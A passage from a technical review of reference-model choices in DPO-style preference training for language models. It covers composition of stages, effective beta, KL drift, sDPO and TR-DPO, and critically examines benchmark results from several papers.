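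The tuning is still less equal than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers chose the settings with the lowest validation loss, but losses at different values of β are not on the same scale. A relative margin of 10 nats gives a DPO loss of 0.313 at β = 0.1 and 0.644 at β = 0.01, so selecting by loss can rule out a small β that would have produced better text. They also used some checkpoints released by SimPO's developers instead of training every model themselves.

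The rest of the training recipe can matter more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both applied DPO to SFT versions of Mistral 7B, using UltraFeedback, and both tried β = 0.01, but their best win rates were 16.3% and 22.6% respectively. That 6.3-point gap is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO on the same model. The two setups differed in batch size and number of passes over the data, among other things.

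Tuned DPO therefore seems to match or beat ORPO, but it only partly closes the gap with SimPO. Some of SimPO's remaining advantage may come from dividing by length, which DPO can also do while keeping its reference. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length was consistently second-best, and its results varied less between settings than ordinary DPO's.

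The chat benchmarks also don't measure what a model loses in training, which an anchor is meant to limit. On the six other tests, DPO had a higher average than SimPO in three of the four cases. The clearest difference was with Llama 3 Instruct, whose score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 77.3 to 76.4 with DPO and to 72.5 with SimPO. Hybrid-DPO raised the six-test average in every case, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was always lower than the starting model's, by 0.6 to 4.5 points.

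## What follows mathematically when each stage takes the last model as its reference

Developers who run several DPO stages often use the model from each stage as the reference for the next. If every stage reached its exact optimum, a short formula would give the final model in terms of the original model and the rewards of all the stages. By this formula, the pull towards the original model weakens with every stage, even when β stays the same.

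### The composition formula

Call the original model π_0 and the model after stage k π_k. Stage k has its own reward r_k and coefficient β_k, and its reference is π_(k−1). The optimum from which Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO then becomes

π_k(y | x) = π_(k−1)(y | x) · exp(r_k(x, y)/β_k) / Z_k(x)

The same formula applies to π_(k−1), π_(k−2) and so on. Substituting it repeatedly, down to π_0, gives

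π_K(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · exp(r_1(x, y)/β_1 + … + r_K(x, y)/β_K) / [Z_1(x) · … · Z_K(x)]

The product of the Z terms depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a single normalising constant. The final model is proportional to the original model multiplied by the exponential of the summed rewards, each divided by its β. The margin between two answers follows the same rule. If g_k is the reward gap between them in stage k, then

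Δ_K = Δ_0 + g_1/β_1 + … + g_K/β_K

Because the stages' rewards add together, their order doesn't affect the final model if every stage reaches its exact optimum. If an experiment with the same rewards finds that order matters, at least one stage did not reach its exact optimum.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for a model that processes images and text and is trained on easy, then medium, then hard pairs. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) proves a more general version, in which r_k is the implicit reward, β_k · log[π_k/π_(k−1)]. This version holds for any sequence of models, however badly trained, because the log-ratios between successive models add up to the log-ratio between the last and the first. The models need to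 be exact optima only for the further claim that the implicit rewards match the preferences behind the data.

Training on datasets in sequence, with the reference reset to the latest model at each stage, adds their rewards, while pooling the datasets roughly averages them. Suppose the labels in one dataset follow a reward gap of 1 between answers A and B, while the labellers of another have no preference between them. The original model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and β = 1. Training in two stages gives A a probability of 73%, because the dataset without a preference adds nothing to the reward gap. In a pooled dataset with equal shares of both, A wins 62% of comparisons, so the optimal model gives it a probability of 62%.

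### The effective β

If all K stages have the same reward and the same β, the exponent is K · r(x, y)/β. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that the result is the optimum of a single stage with the original model as reference and a coefficient of β/K. When the coefficients differ, their reciprocals add:

1/β_effective = 1/β_1 + … + 1/β_K

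Three stages at β = 0.1 have an effective β of 0.033. A stage at 0.1 followed by one at 0.01 has an effective β of 0.009, so the weaker constraint mostly determines the result. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Tulu 2 did best at β = 0.02 and collapsed at 0.005, which is the effective β of four stages at 0.02 if each reaches its optimum. Real stages usually stop well short of their optimum, so four of them wouldn't necessarily cause a collapse, but a β safe for one stage may not be safe for several.

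Repeating the same preferences also exaggerates them. If labellers prefer one answer 75% of the time, or by 3 to 1, the exact optimum of one stage multiplies that answer's odds by 3^(1/β). Three stages on the same preferences have the same effect as one stage in which labellers preferred the answer by 27 to 1, or 96% of the time. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, each stage uses the previous posterior as its prior. This is correct when the new labels bring new evidence, but repeating labels counts the same evidence again.

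He and colleagues speed up repeated DPO with momentum, an extra step that moves each new reference further in the direction of the latest update. After three stages with the same reward and a momentum of 0.5, the reward's total weight under their formula is 4.25/β, compared with 3/β for ordinary resets. Momentum therefore also weakens the effective constraint that keeps the model close to the original.

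### Mirror descent and the proximal-point method

Optimisation theory calls this kind of repeated step mirror descent. An ordinary gradient step maximises a straight-line approximation of the objective, minus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent allows other measures of distance, called Bregman divergences, as *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024) explains. KL divergence is one of them. With KL as the distance, a step multiplies each probability by a positive factor and then normalises, as a stage of preference training does at its optimum. The step size is 1/β. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes one KL-penalised improvement of a policy as one iteration of mirror descent.

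He and colleagues interpret repeated DPO as a proximal-point method, which optimises the objective itself at each step instead of a straight-line approximation. Expected reward is already linear in the policy's probabilities, so for a fixed reward the two methods take identical steps. (It is not linear in the weights of a neural network, which is one reason why real training is harder.)

Both methods move the policy towards the maximum of the expected reward alone, and the KL penalty affects only how fast it gets there. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that after T exact stages, the expected reward is within β · log C / T of the highest possible. Here C is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the original model's probability of giving a best answer. If p is 1 in 1,000 for every prompt and β = 0.1, the shortfall is at most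 0.69 after one stage and 0.07 after ten.

Huang and colleagues see this as an argument for resetting the reference. With a fixed reference, a policy can get close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak from the start, and a weak penalty lets the policy move away from the best answer during training. They construct a case where the original model gives the best answer fairly often, yet REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, first drives that answer's probability almost to zero, even as expected reward rises. The number of steps the algorithm needs grows exponentially as the permitted gap from the maximum reward shrinks, even with exact gradients. Frequent resets allow a strong penalty in every stage, so no stage moves the policy far enough to lose the best answer. The proofs concern reinforcement learning with known rewards and don't automatically carry over to DPO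 on a fixed set of preference pairs.

Reaching the maximum reward is desirable only if the reward is correct. It usually is for mathematics problems with checkable answers, but a reward learned from preferences contains errors. The reference model is there partly to limit how far the policy can exploit those errors, and repeatedly replacing it with the latest model eventually removes that limit.

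### Distance from the last model and from the original

Suppose again that the original model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and that A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The table shows three exact stages at β = 1, each using the previous model as its reference.

| Stage | Probability of A | KL from previous model (nats) | Sum of the steps so far | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
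| 1 | 73% | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.067 | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.031 | 0.209 | 0.502 |

Each step from one model to the next is smaller than the one before, but the distance from the original grows to more than twice the sum of the steps. Anyone who monitored only the distance from the previous model might conclude that training was settling down. The log-ratio between the third model and the original is the sum of the log-ratios from the three stages. The KL divergence averages this sum over the third model's answers, and the third model gives A more often than the earlier models did because every stage raised A's probability.

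The size of the discrepancy depends on whether the stages shift the model in the same direction. If the second stage had favoured B by the same amount, it would have returned the model to its starting point, so the total distance would have been zero even though the steps measured 0.111 and 0.120 nats. If the second stage had rewarded an unrelated quality, the steps would have added up exactly to the total distance.

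The steps between successive models don't always shrink. Suppose the original model gives the better answer only 1% of the time, and β = 0.5. Over four stages, that probability rises to 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. The KL divergences of each model from the previous one are 0.08, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.12 nats. These add up to 0.96 nats, but the final model's divergence from the original is 4.3 nats.

Li and colleagues point out that resetting the reference returns the KL divergence to zero at the start of each stage. They count this as an advantage because a distant reference no longer constrains the policy. The reset changes only the reference, so the model is still as far from the original as it was before. To track total drift, developers have to keep the original model and measure the divergence from it as well.

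### Estimating both distances

Both distances are averages over the current policy's answers, so one set of samples is enough. A program draws answers from π_K and computes each answer's log-probability under π_K, π_(K−1) and π_0. The average of log π_K − log π_(K−1) estimates the distance from the previous model, and the average of log π_K − log π_0 estimates the distance from the original. Tracking total drift adds one pass of the original model over each sampled answer.

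A single answer is a poor guide to the distance between two models because its log-ratio can be negative. After the second stage in the table, A has a log-ratio of 0.19 relative to the previous model and B has −0.81. Relative to the original, the values are 0.57 and −1.43. In this example, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 2,300 answers for the distance from the previous model and about 390 for the larger distance from the original.

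Answers from the preference dataset can't replace fresh samples, since they usually come from a different distribution. Even fresh samples can miss rare but extreme changes. If one answer in 1,000 has a log-ratio of 100 nats, those answers add 0.1 nats to the divergence, but a sample of 100 answers will miss them about nine times out of ten.

A less noisy method compares the models' full next-token distributions at every position in a sampled answer, then adds up the divergences. This gives the same expected value without the randomness from which token the policy drew at each position. To save memory, a program can store only the most probable tokens and merge the rest into one group. Zhang proves that this shortcut understates the divergence by the amount within the merged group. If two models both give the merged tokens 5% of the probability but divide it differently, the shortcut misses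 that difference. Zhang also notes that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities even with identical weights, so it is safer to score all the models with the same program.

### Four choices of start and reference

The starting checkpoint and the reference are separate choices, and each can be either the previous stage's model or the original model. The table shows the consequences for stage K, without the normalising constants.

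| Start | Reference | Initial loss on a pair | Ideal optimum | What earlier stages leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage | Last stage | 0.693 | π_(K−1) · exp(r_K/β) | All earlier rewards |
| Last stage | Original | −log σ(β(Δ_(K−1) − Δ_0)) | π_0 · exp(r_K/β) | Nothing at the optimum |
| Original | Last stage | −log σ(β(Δ_0 − Δ_(K−1))) | π_(K−1) · exp(r_K/β) | All earlier rewards, if the pairs convey them |
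| Original | Original | 0.693 | π_0 · exp(r_K/β) | Nothing |

A first logged loss that differs clearly from 0.693 is a sign that the start and the reference are different models.

In sDPO, Kim and colleagues use the model from the last stage as both the starting point and the reference. They also tried starting from the original SFT model with the last stage as reference, but rejected this for the sake of stable training because the initial loss was much higher. The loss was higher because the original model had a lower margin than the reference. On the second-stage pairs, the average margin was −38.6 nats under the original model and −25.1 under the model from the first stage. With β = 0.1, a pair with exactly those margins starts with a loss of 1.58 and a weight of 0.79 in the rejected setup. If training instead starts from the last stage and uses the original model as reference, the same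 pair starts with a loss of 0.23 and a weight of 0.21, so it has much less influence from the beginning.

Suppose a stage starts from the last stage's model but keeps the original model as its reference. The optimum depends only on the reference, the current reward and β, not on the starting checkpoint. If training reached that optimum, it would erase everything the model had learned in earlier stages, except where the current reward favours the same behaviour.

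For example, suppose answers can be polite or rude and correct or incorrect, and the original model gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. The first stage gives polite answers a reward of 1, and the second gives correct answers a reward of 1, both with β = 1. After the first stage, 73% of answers are polite. If the second stage reaches its optimum, 73% of answers are correct in all four set-ups, but the share of polite answers depends on the reference.

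| Start | Reference | Polite answers at the optimum | Halfway to the optimum | With no pairs that compare polite and rude answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage | Last stage | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Last stage | Original | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Original | Last stage | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| Original | Original | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training for correctness with the original model as the reference undoes the earlier politeness training. Some pairs compare a polite answer with an equally correct rude one, and labellers who care only about correctness choose between these at random. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the policy has the same margin between the two answers as the original model, so training pushes politeness back down to 50%.

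If training stops when every margin has moved halfway to its target, the start and the reference matter equally. If the dataset contains no pairs that compare polite and rude answers, the reference has no influence on politeness at all, and the policy keeps whatever its starting checkpoint had. A true KL penalty would still pull politeness towards the reference in that case. In DPO, the reference can preserve or erase earlier training only through the pairs in the current dataset. (The table assumes that the probabilities of different answers can change independently. In a real model, training on correctness could also change politeness through the shared weights.)

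Developers can also combine the two references. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) penalises distance from both the original model and the latest one, which gives

π_(k+1) ∝ π_0^w · π_k^(1−w) · exp(ηQ)

Here η is the step size, Q is the estimated value of an answer, and w is the share of the penalty that refers to the original model. With η = 1, w = 0.5 and a constant value gap of 1, the probability of the better answer in the 50/50 example rises to 73%, 82% and 85% over the first three stages, and never exceeds 88%. With resets alone, it would approach 100%. The drawback is that the influence of each stage's reward halves with every later stage. A DPO program could do the same by using a weighted average of the original and previous models' margins as Δ_ref.

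### Where the algebra fails

The formula assumes that each stage learns the right reward for every possible answer and then reaches the optimum for it. Finite data already breaks this assumption, because the DPO loss on a pair with a single label has no minimum. Resetting the reference returns the pair's weight to 0.5, where it started, so the margin can grow further if the pair appears again. At β = 0.1, a pair whose implicit preference reaches 95% in each of three stages ends with a margin 88 nats above the original model's, compared with 29 after a single stage.

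Errors accumulate in the same way as rewards. Fu and Xue (2026) warn in *TPMM-DPO* that a model trained on wrong labels passes its bias on when it becomes the next reference. Independent errors partly cancel out across stages, but a constant bias adds up. If a judge overrates long answers by 0.1 and β = 0.1, one exact stage multiplies the odds of long answers by 2.7, and three multiply them by 20.

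The bound by He and colleagues on the shortfall in reward shows the resulting trade-off between optimisation error and statistical error. The optimisation error falls roughly in proportion to β/T over T rounds. The statistical error comes from learning each round's reward from only N pairs. It shrinks as N or β grows, but increases with the number of rounds. He and colleagues summarise this increase as √T, although their theorem also adds up a coverage term for each round, so the increase would be closer to T if those terms stayed constant. More rounds therefore help only while the data are good enough, and lowering β to make faster progress increases the statistical error.

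Early stopping has a more predictable effect, at least when all stages use the same reward. If each of K stages moves every margin a fraction f of the way to that stage's target, the effective β is β/(fK). Four stages that each go halfway are equivalent to two complete ones. But real training doesn't move all margins by the same fraction, because some preferences are easier to learn than others.

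Huang and colleagues calculate how accurate each stage must be for their guarantee to hold. With C = 10, each model in a three-stage sequence must be within about 0.00008 nats of its stage's exact optimum, and each model in a ten-stage sequence must be within about 0.000005. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less accurate stages may still work well. But nobody could verify such accuracy by sampling answers from a language model, so we can infer little about practical runs from the guarantee.

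Missing coverage is the most serious problem because it doesn't show up in the loss. In the earlier example, where the pairs compared only two of the three possible answers, a stage could cut the chosen answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.03 by moving probability to the third answer. If the next stage repeated that shift from its new reference, the chosen answer's probability would fall to 0.0013. In each stage, the relative margin would still rise by 1.10 nats, the same as in healthy training.

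New data from each successive model could help, because they cover what that model now produces. Shu and colleagues prove that if good answers have a clear lead in reward, spreading a fixed number of samples over several exact stages is more likely to produce at least one good answer than drawing every sample from the original model. In the earlier case where the better answer starts at 1% and β = 0.5, 100 answers from the original model include it 63% of the time, while drawing 25 answers before each of four stages finds it almost every time. However, the proof assumes that every stage, including the first, reaches its exact optimum. The first 25 answers don't include the better answer 78% of the time, which leaves a real model with no example of it to learn from, and later samples may never improve.

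## Updating the reference on a fixed set of preference pairs

Developers with a fixed preference dataset can still change the reference during training. Stepwise DPO (sDPO) splits the data into parts, trains on them in stages, and updates the reference between stages. Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) updates it repeatedly within a single run. Both methods beat ordinary DPO in the papers that introduced them. However, sDPO's gain depended on the order of the data, and part of TR-DPO's gain probably comes from letting the model move further from its starting point, which a smaller β would also allow.

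### Stepwise DPO

In the procedure of Kim and colleagues, the developer

1. splits the preference data into chunks and sorts them from easy to hard;
2. runs DPO on the easiest chunk, with the SFT model as both starting checkpoint and reference;
3. runs DPO on the next chunk, with the model from the last stage in both roles, and continues until the data run out.

Each pair appears in only one stage, so the model sees as much data as in an ordinary run. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO on successive datasets, sets the reference the same way because this matches how developers fine-tune.

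Kim and colleagues sort the chunks by how often the initial model gives the chosen answer a higher reward than the rejected one, putting the datasets with the highest share first. The initial model's implicit reward relative to itself is zero for every answer, so the ranking presumably uses plain log-probabilities. In their experiment, about 12,000 pairs from the OpenOrca dataset came before about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

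They justify the resets by treating the reference margin as a lower bound that should become stricter with each stage. The bound holds on average over the training pairs if the average loss is below its starting value of 0.693. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss is at least as large as the loss at the average relative margin, so an average loss below 0.693 means the average relative margin must be positive.

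Individual pairs can still fall below the bound. At β = 0.1, relative margins of +30 and −10 nats give losses of 0.049 and 1.313, which average 0.681. The average loss has improved, although the policy ranks one pair worse than the reference did. The argument also covers only the current chunk, so training on UltraFeedback could undo gains on OpenOrca. A stricter bound also doesn't pull the policy upwards when a stage begins, because the policy and the reference are then the same model.

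Kim and colleagues tested the method on SOLAR 10.7B, using four benchmarks of science questions, common sense, general knowledge and resistance to popular misconceptions.

| Training | Average | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.51 | 67.32 | 85.96 | 65.95 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all the data | 72.67 | 69.62 | 87.16 | 66.00 | 67.90 |
| sDPO, easy to hard | 74.31 | 71.33 | 88.08 | 65.39 | 72.45 |
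| sDPO, random split | 72.56 | 69.20 | 87.27 | 65.96 | 67.81 |

When the preference pairs were split at random, sDPO did no better than ordinary DPO, so resetting the reference model does not by itself explain the gain of 1.64 points. About 70% of that gain came from TruthfulQA, while the MMLU score fell slightly.

The four benchmarks only compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so the researchers added two that require the model to write. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the SFT model scored 60.48, DPO 61.02 and sDPO 68.83. On MT-Bench the scores were 7.14, 7.35 and 7.43. The EQ-Bench gain is large, but better formatting could account for some of it because the test requires answers in a fixed format. Without a random-split run on these two tests, we also can't tell whether the gain came from the resets or from the order.

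### Resets combined with a curriculum

The comparison on SOLAR lacks a run with sorted data and a fixed reference. Li and colleagues include such a run in their experiments on LLaVA, a family of models that answer questions about images. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, or statements that contradict the image. They scored each pair's difficulty by adding three standardised measures: the model's uncertainty, the similarity in meaning between the two images, and the visual difference between them. Training used 5,000 easy pairs, then 9,000 medium ones, then 7,000 hard ones, with a new reference for each stage. Their loss extends DPO with preferences between images, so the absolute results are weak evidence about ordinary DPO, but all four runs in their ablation used the same loss.

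The table shows these runs alongside those on SOLAR. The object column gives a hallucination rate on 300 image descriptions, and the question column gives a hallucination rate on 96 questions about images. Lower is better in both.

| Training | SOLAR: average score | LLaVA: objects | LLaVA: questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, fixed reference | 72.67 | 9.0% | 41.7% |
| Random order, resets | 72.56 | 9.0% | 39.6% |
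| Easy to hard, fixed reference | – | 9.7% | 37.5% |
| Easy to hard, resets | 74.31 | 7.0% | 32.3% |

In both experiments, resets barely helped when the data was in random order. On LLaVA, sorting without resets gave mixed results, and only combining sorting with resets improved both measures. However, the samples are small, and chance could explain the combination's lead over resets alone, which was about six of the 300 descriptions and seven of the 96 questions.

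Li and colleagues also trained in the reverse order, from hard pairs to easy ones. The object hallucination rate was 10.0% after the hard pairs, then rose to 11.3% after the medium ones and 12.3% after the easy ones. They conclude that a model needs to learn from simple examples first. But the easy pairs came mainly from a different source, so the type of data in the final stage may matter as much as its difficulty. The same objection applies to sDPO, because its stages used two different datasets, whereas its random split mixed them.

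Some results also got worse in the hard stage of the normal curriculum. That stage cut object hallucinations in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 from 25.3% to 20.3%, but the model's score on a test of everyday questions about images fell from 64.7 to 61.5. The 13-billion-parameter version hallucinated on 39% of the 96 questions after the medium stage and on 46% after the hard one.

### Why reusing pairs is risky

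Neither sDPO nor this curriculum trains on a pair again after a reset. That matters because a model that has already trained on a set of pairs can have a much higher margin on them. On the UltraFeedback pairs, Kim and colleagues measured an average margin of −38.60 nats for the SFT model, −25.10 after the OpenOrca stage, and 84.35 after training on the UltraFeedback pairs themselves.

The first stage raised the margin by 13.5 nats on pairs the model had never seen, which suggests that some of what it learned from OpenOrca carried over. The researchers treat this as a sign of better alignment. But margins are summed over whole answers, so a shift in the model's preference for long or short answers could also change them.

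The second stage raised the average margin by another 109 nats. At β = 0.1, a pair with that relative margin has a weight of about 0.00002, so further training would hardly affect it. If the developer made this model the reference and used the same pair again, the pair's weight would return to 0.5, about 28,000 times as large. The loss would no longer count the margin the model had already gained on the pair, so training would raise it further, whether the label is right or wrong.

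A reset also removes useful differences in the pairs' weights. Suppose the relative margin is +20 nats on a pair that the model learned easily and −10 on one that it ranks worse than before. At β = 0.1, their weights are 0.12 and 0.73, so training concentrates on the second pair. After a reset, both weights are 0.5. Pan and colleagues object that frequent updates in TR-DPO make the weights more nearly equal and weaken the reference as a regulariser.

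Their own method, Pre-DPO, also reuses pairs, but the policy restarts from the SFT checkpoint and has to gain the margin again. The weight on a pair falls back to 0.5 once the policy has caught up with the reference. With this restart, reusing the data improved scores by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

### Updating the reference within a run

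Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed TR-DPO, which has two versions. A soft update blends the weights of the two models after every training step:

θ_ref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_ref

A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. With α = 0, the soft version is ordinary DPO. The method is named after trust-region optimisation, which limits how far each step can move from the current point. The updates added only 3% to 4% to DPO's training time, but the reference has to stay in memory because its log-probabilities keep changing.

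The method is meant to reduce overoptimisation, and the argument for it concerns the curvature of the loss. Writing u for β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), the matrix of second derivatives for one pair is

∇²L = −σ(−u) · ∇²u + σ(−u) · σ(u) · ∇u ∇uᵀ

At the start of training, u is zero and the two multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25. At u = 5, both are below 0.007, so the loss is nearly flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that if early training lowers the probability of chosen answers, the flat loss makes the drop hard to reverse, and the lost probability stays on answers outside the data. Updating the reference brings u back towards zero and restores the curvature.

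The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that chosen answers will recover. A reset makes a pair's gradient larger without changing its direction, so if training was lowering the chosen answer's probability before the reset, it may now lower it further. The second term in the formula measures curvature only along changes in the margin, so it can't counteract a fall in probability that both answers share.

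The researchers tested their hypothesis on a toy problem with nine possible sequences of actions. They trained a tiny recurrent network to imitate three of the sequences, then ran DPO for 200 passes on a single pair made from two of them. Averaged over 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair. TR-DPO, with α = 0.6 or τ = 8, made the chosen sequence more likely and the sequences outside the pair less likely. IPO behaved like DPO, and updating the reference helped it in the same way. KTO, a related loss based on prospect theory, showed no overoptimisation whether or not the reference was updated.

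This result supports the hypothesis, but there is a simpler explanation. Copying the policy into the reference every eight steps keeps the weight on the pair high, so TR-DPO in effect trains for longer. Ordinary DPO might have reached the same point with a smaller β or more steps.

### Results on Pythia and Llama 3

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran their first tests on text with Pythia models, trained on either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues or summaries of Reddit posts. They tried eight values of α and up to five of τ on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, then used α = 0.6 and τ = 512 for all sizes. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each TR-DPO model with those of a DPO model trained at the same β of 0.05. The table gives TR-DPO's wins and losses; the rest were ties.

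| Model size | α = 0.6: dialogue | α = 0.6: summaries | τ = 512: dialogue | τ = 512: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 42.4% – 32.4% | 46.4% – 41.8% | 39.8% – 36.8% | 47.4% – 42.0% |
| 6.9B | 35.0% – 40.6% | 40.0% – 47.8% | 39.6% – 37.4% | 49.4% – 41.0% |
| 12B | 40.0% – 36.0% | 43.8% – 45.0% | 39.4% – 34.2% | 42.0% – 45.6% |

TR-DPO won all four comparisons at 2.8 billion parameters, but the researchers had chosen α and τ using test results for that model. On the two larger models, which give a fairer test, TR-DPO won four comparisons and lost four.

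The paper highlights the 8.4-point lead that resetting the reference gave the 6.9-billion-parameter summariser. That lead is odd, because the reset should barely matter. One pass over 73,396 pairs in batches of 128 takes only about 573 steps, so with τ = 512 the reference changes once, when 61 steps remain and the learning rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak. These last steps contribute less than 2% of the learning rate summed over the run. A lead of this size would arise by chance about one time in twenty, but resets also gave IPO and KTO leads of 14 and 15 points at the same model size and interval, which chance is unlikely to explain. The program may therefore have counted steps differently from the paper's description.

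The Llama 3 experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and UltraFeedback prompts. The SFT model trained on the dataset's existing answers, while the Instruct model trained on pairs of its own answers, ranked by a small reward model. The best settings were now α = 0.8 and τ = 32, and this τ gives about 14 resets in a run.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
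|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| SFT | TR-DPO, α = 0.8 | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.3% |
| SFT | TR-DPO, τ = 32 | 27.7% | 25.7% | 20.2% |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Instruct | TR-DPO, α = 0.8 | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| Instruct | TR-DPO, τ = 32 | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |

The SFT model's nine-point gain is far larger than sampling error. The Instruct model's unadjusted win rate also rose by about nine points, but its length-adjusted rate rose by only three, so longer answers probably account for much of its improvement. TR-DPO made almost no difference on MixEval, a collection of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests. The SFT model scored 71.2 after DPO, and 71.1 or 71.3 after TR-DPO.

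The comparison also gives TR-DPO an advantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues copied DPO's scores from the SimPO paper, but used AlpacaEval 2 itself to help choose among eight values of α and five of τ for TR-DPO. Yuan and colleagues later got 24.3% from ordinary DPO at β = 0.01, also with a Llama 3 8B SFT model and UltraFeedback. Against that score, TR-DPO's lead shrinks from nine points to about three, though differences in set-up make comparisons between papers uncertain.

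The results are also hard to reconcile with soft updates at every step. If the policy moves steadily, soft updates keep the reference (1 − α)/α steps behind it, or nine steps for α = 0.1. Hard updates every 16 steps keep it 7.5 steps behind on average, so the two settings should behave similarly. On the Llama 3 SFT model, however, soft updates scored 17.2% and hard updates 26.4%. One possible explanation is that the training code blended the policy into the reference less often than every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the version in Hugging Face's library as blending only at fixed intervals. Anyone who copies a published α should therefore check how often the code applies it.

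### Are resets just a smaller β?

A reset returns the weights to 0.5, and a smaller β keeps them near 0.5 for longer. A simple calculation shows how similar the effects are. Suppose every pair in the data teaches the same preference, and each step raises its relative margin m by c · σ(−βm). The constant c depends on the learning rate but not on β, since optimisers largely cancel constant scaling of the gradient. Treating the steps as continuous, the relative margin after t steps without a reset satisfies

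m + (e^(βm) − 1)/β = ct

For large t, m grows only logarithmically with t. A reset sets m back to zero, but the policy keeps the margin it has gained, so the total gain is the sum of the gains in the intervals between resets. The table gives this total for β = 0.1 and c = 0.2 nats.

| Reference reset | Gain after 1,000 steps (nats) | Gain after 10,000 steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 29 | 53 |
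| Every 1,000 steps | 29 | 290 |
| Every 100 steps | 79 | 792 |
| Every 10 steps | 98 | 975 |

Without resets, ten times as much training less than doubles the gain. With frequent resets, the loss never saturates and the gain grows in proportion to the number of steps. β then has almost no influence. With a reset every 10 steps, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 only raises the gain after 1,000 steps from 98 to 100 nats. The learning rate and the number of steps become the real limits on how far the policy moves, as they do when β approaches zero. (Real optimisers also enlarge updates when gradients shrink, so ordinary DPO saturates less sharply than in this calculation.)

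The equation also implies that splitting a run into K equal intervals, with a reset between them, gives exactly the same final margin as dividing β by K and never resetting. Unlike the composition formula, this result doesn't require any stage to reach its optimum.

Too many resets should therefore do as much damage as too small a β, and the Pythia experiments fit this prediction. With τ = 64, the 2.8-billion-parameter TR-DPO model won 29.6% of its dialogue comparisons with DPO and lost 51.0%. On Llama 3, training became unstable when τ was below 16 or α was 0.9.

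A fair comparison also needs ordinary DPO runs with a smaller β. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the dialogues with both methods, at several values of β. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergences, the two methods scored about the same. At higher divergences, TR-DPO's ratings were better and peaked higher before declining.

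In one matched comparison, TR-DPO with β = 0.03 ended as far from the SFT model as DPO with β = 0.01. The equivalence predicts almost exactly this because τ = 512 divides a dialogue run into three intervals, although the last is shorter and the learning rate falls throughout the run. But the TR-DPO policy's answers were rated higher than the DPO policy's. The TR-DPO policy also gave higher probabilities to both chosen and rejected answers, which suggests that less probability had moved to answers outside the data.

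This is the best evidence that resets do more than weaken the anchor. The calculation treats a single preference in isolation, so the difference could come from interactions between preferences or from the changing learning rate. The evidence is also limited to one small model and 150 prompts, with GPT-4 as the only judge. At β = 0.01, TR-DPO with α = 0.6 began to repeat words.

### Later tests

Other researchers have found smaller benefits, or none. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that TR-DPO updates the reference on a fixed schedule, whether or not the policy needs to move further from it, and so may increase KL divergence without improving the answers. Their method, ε-DPO, keeps the reference fixed and adjusts β for each pair. It estimates how a slightly smaller or larger β would change the policy's margin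 by extrapolating from the outputs of the policy and the reference. Training then uses the smaller β for that pair if it would increase the margin, or the larger β if that would. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogues, they report a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than TR-DPO's. These results, like those for TR-DPO, come from the method's developers.

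*TUR-DPO* (2026) tests a reference that moves much more slowly, within its own variant of DPO, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. If its coefficient of 0.995 is the share of the old reference kept at each update, as is usual, the reference stays about 200 updates behind a steadily moving policy. Scores rose from 62.4 to 62.8 on GSM8K and from 44.7 to 45.1 on open-ended questions. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy slightly better. The paper recommends the moving reference when it is available but finds the fixed one competitive.

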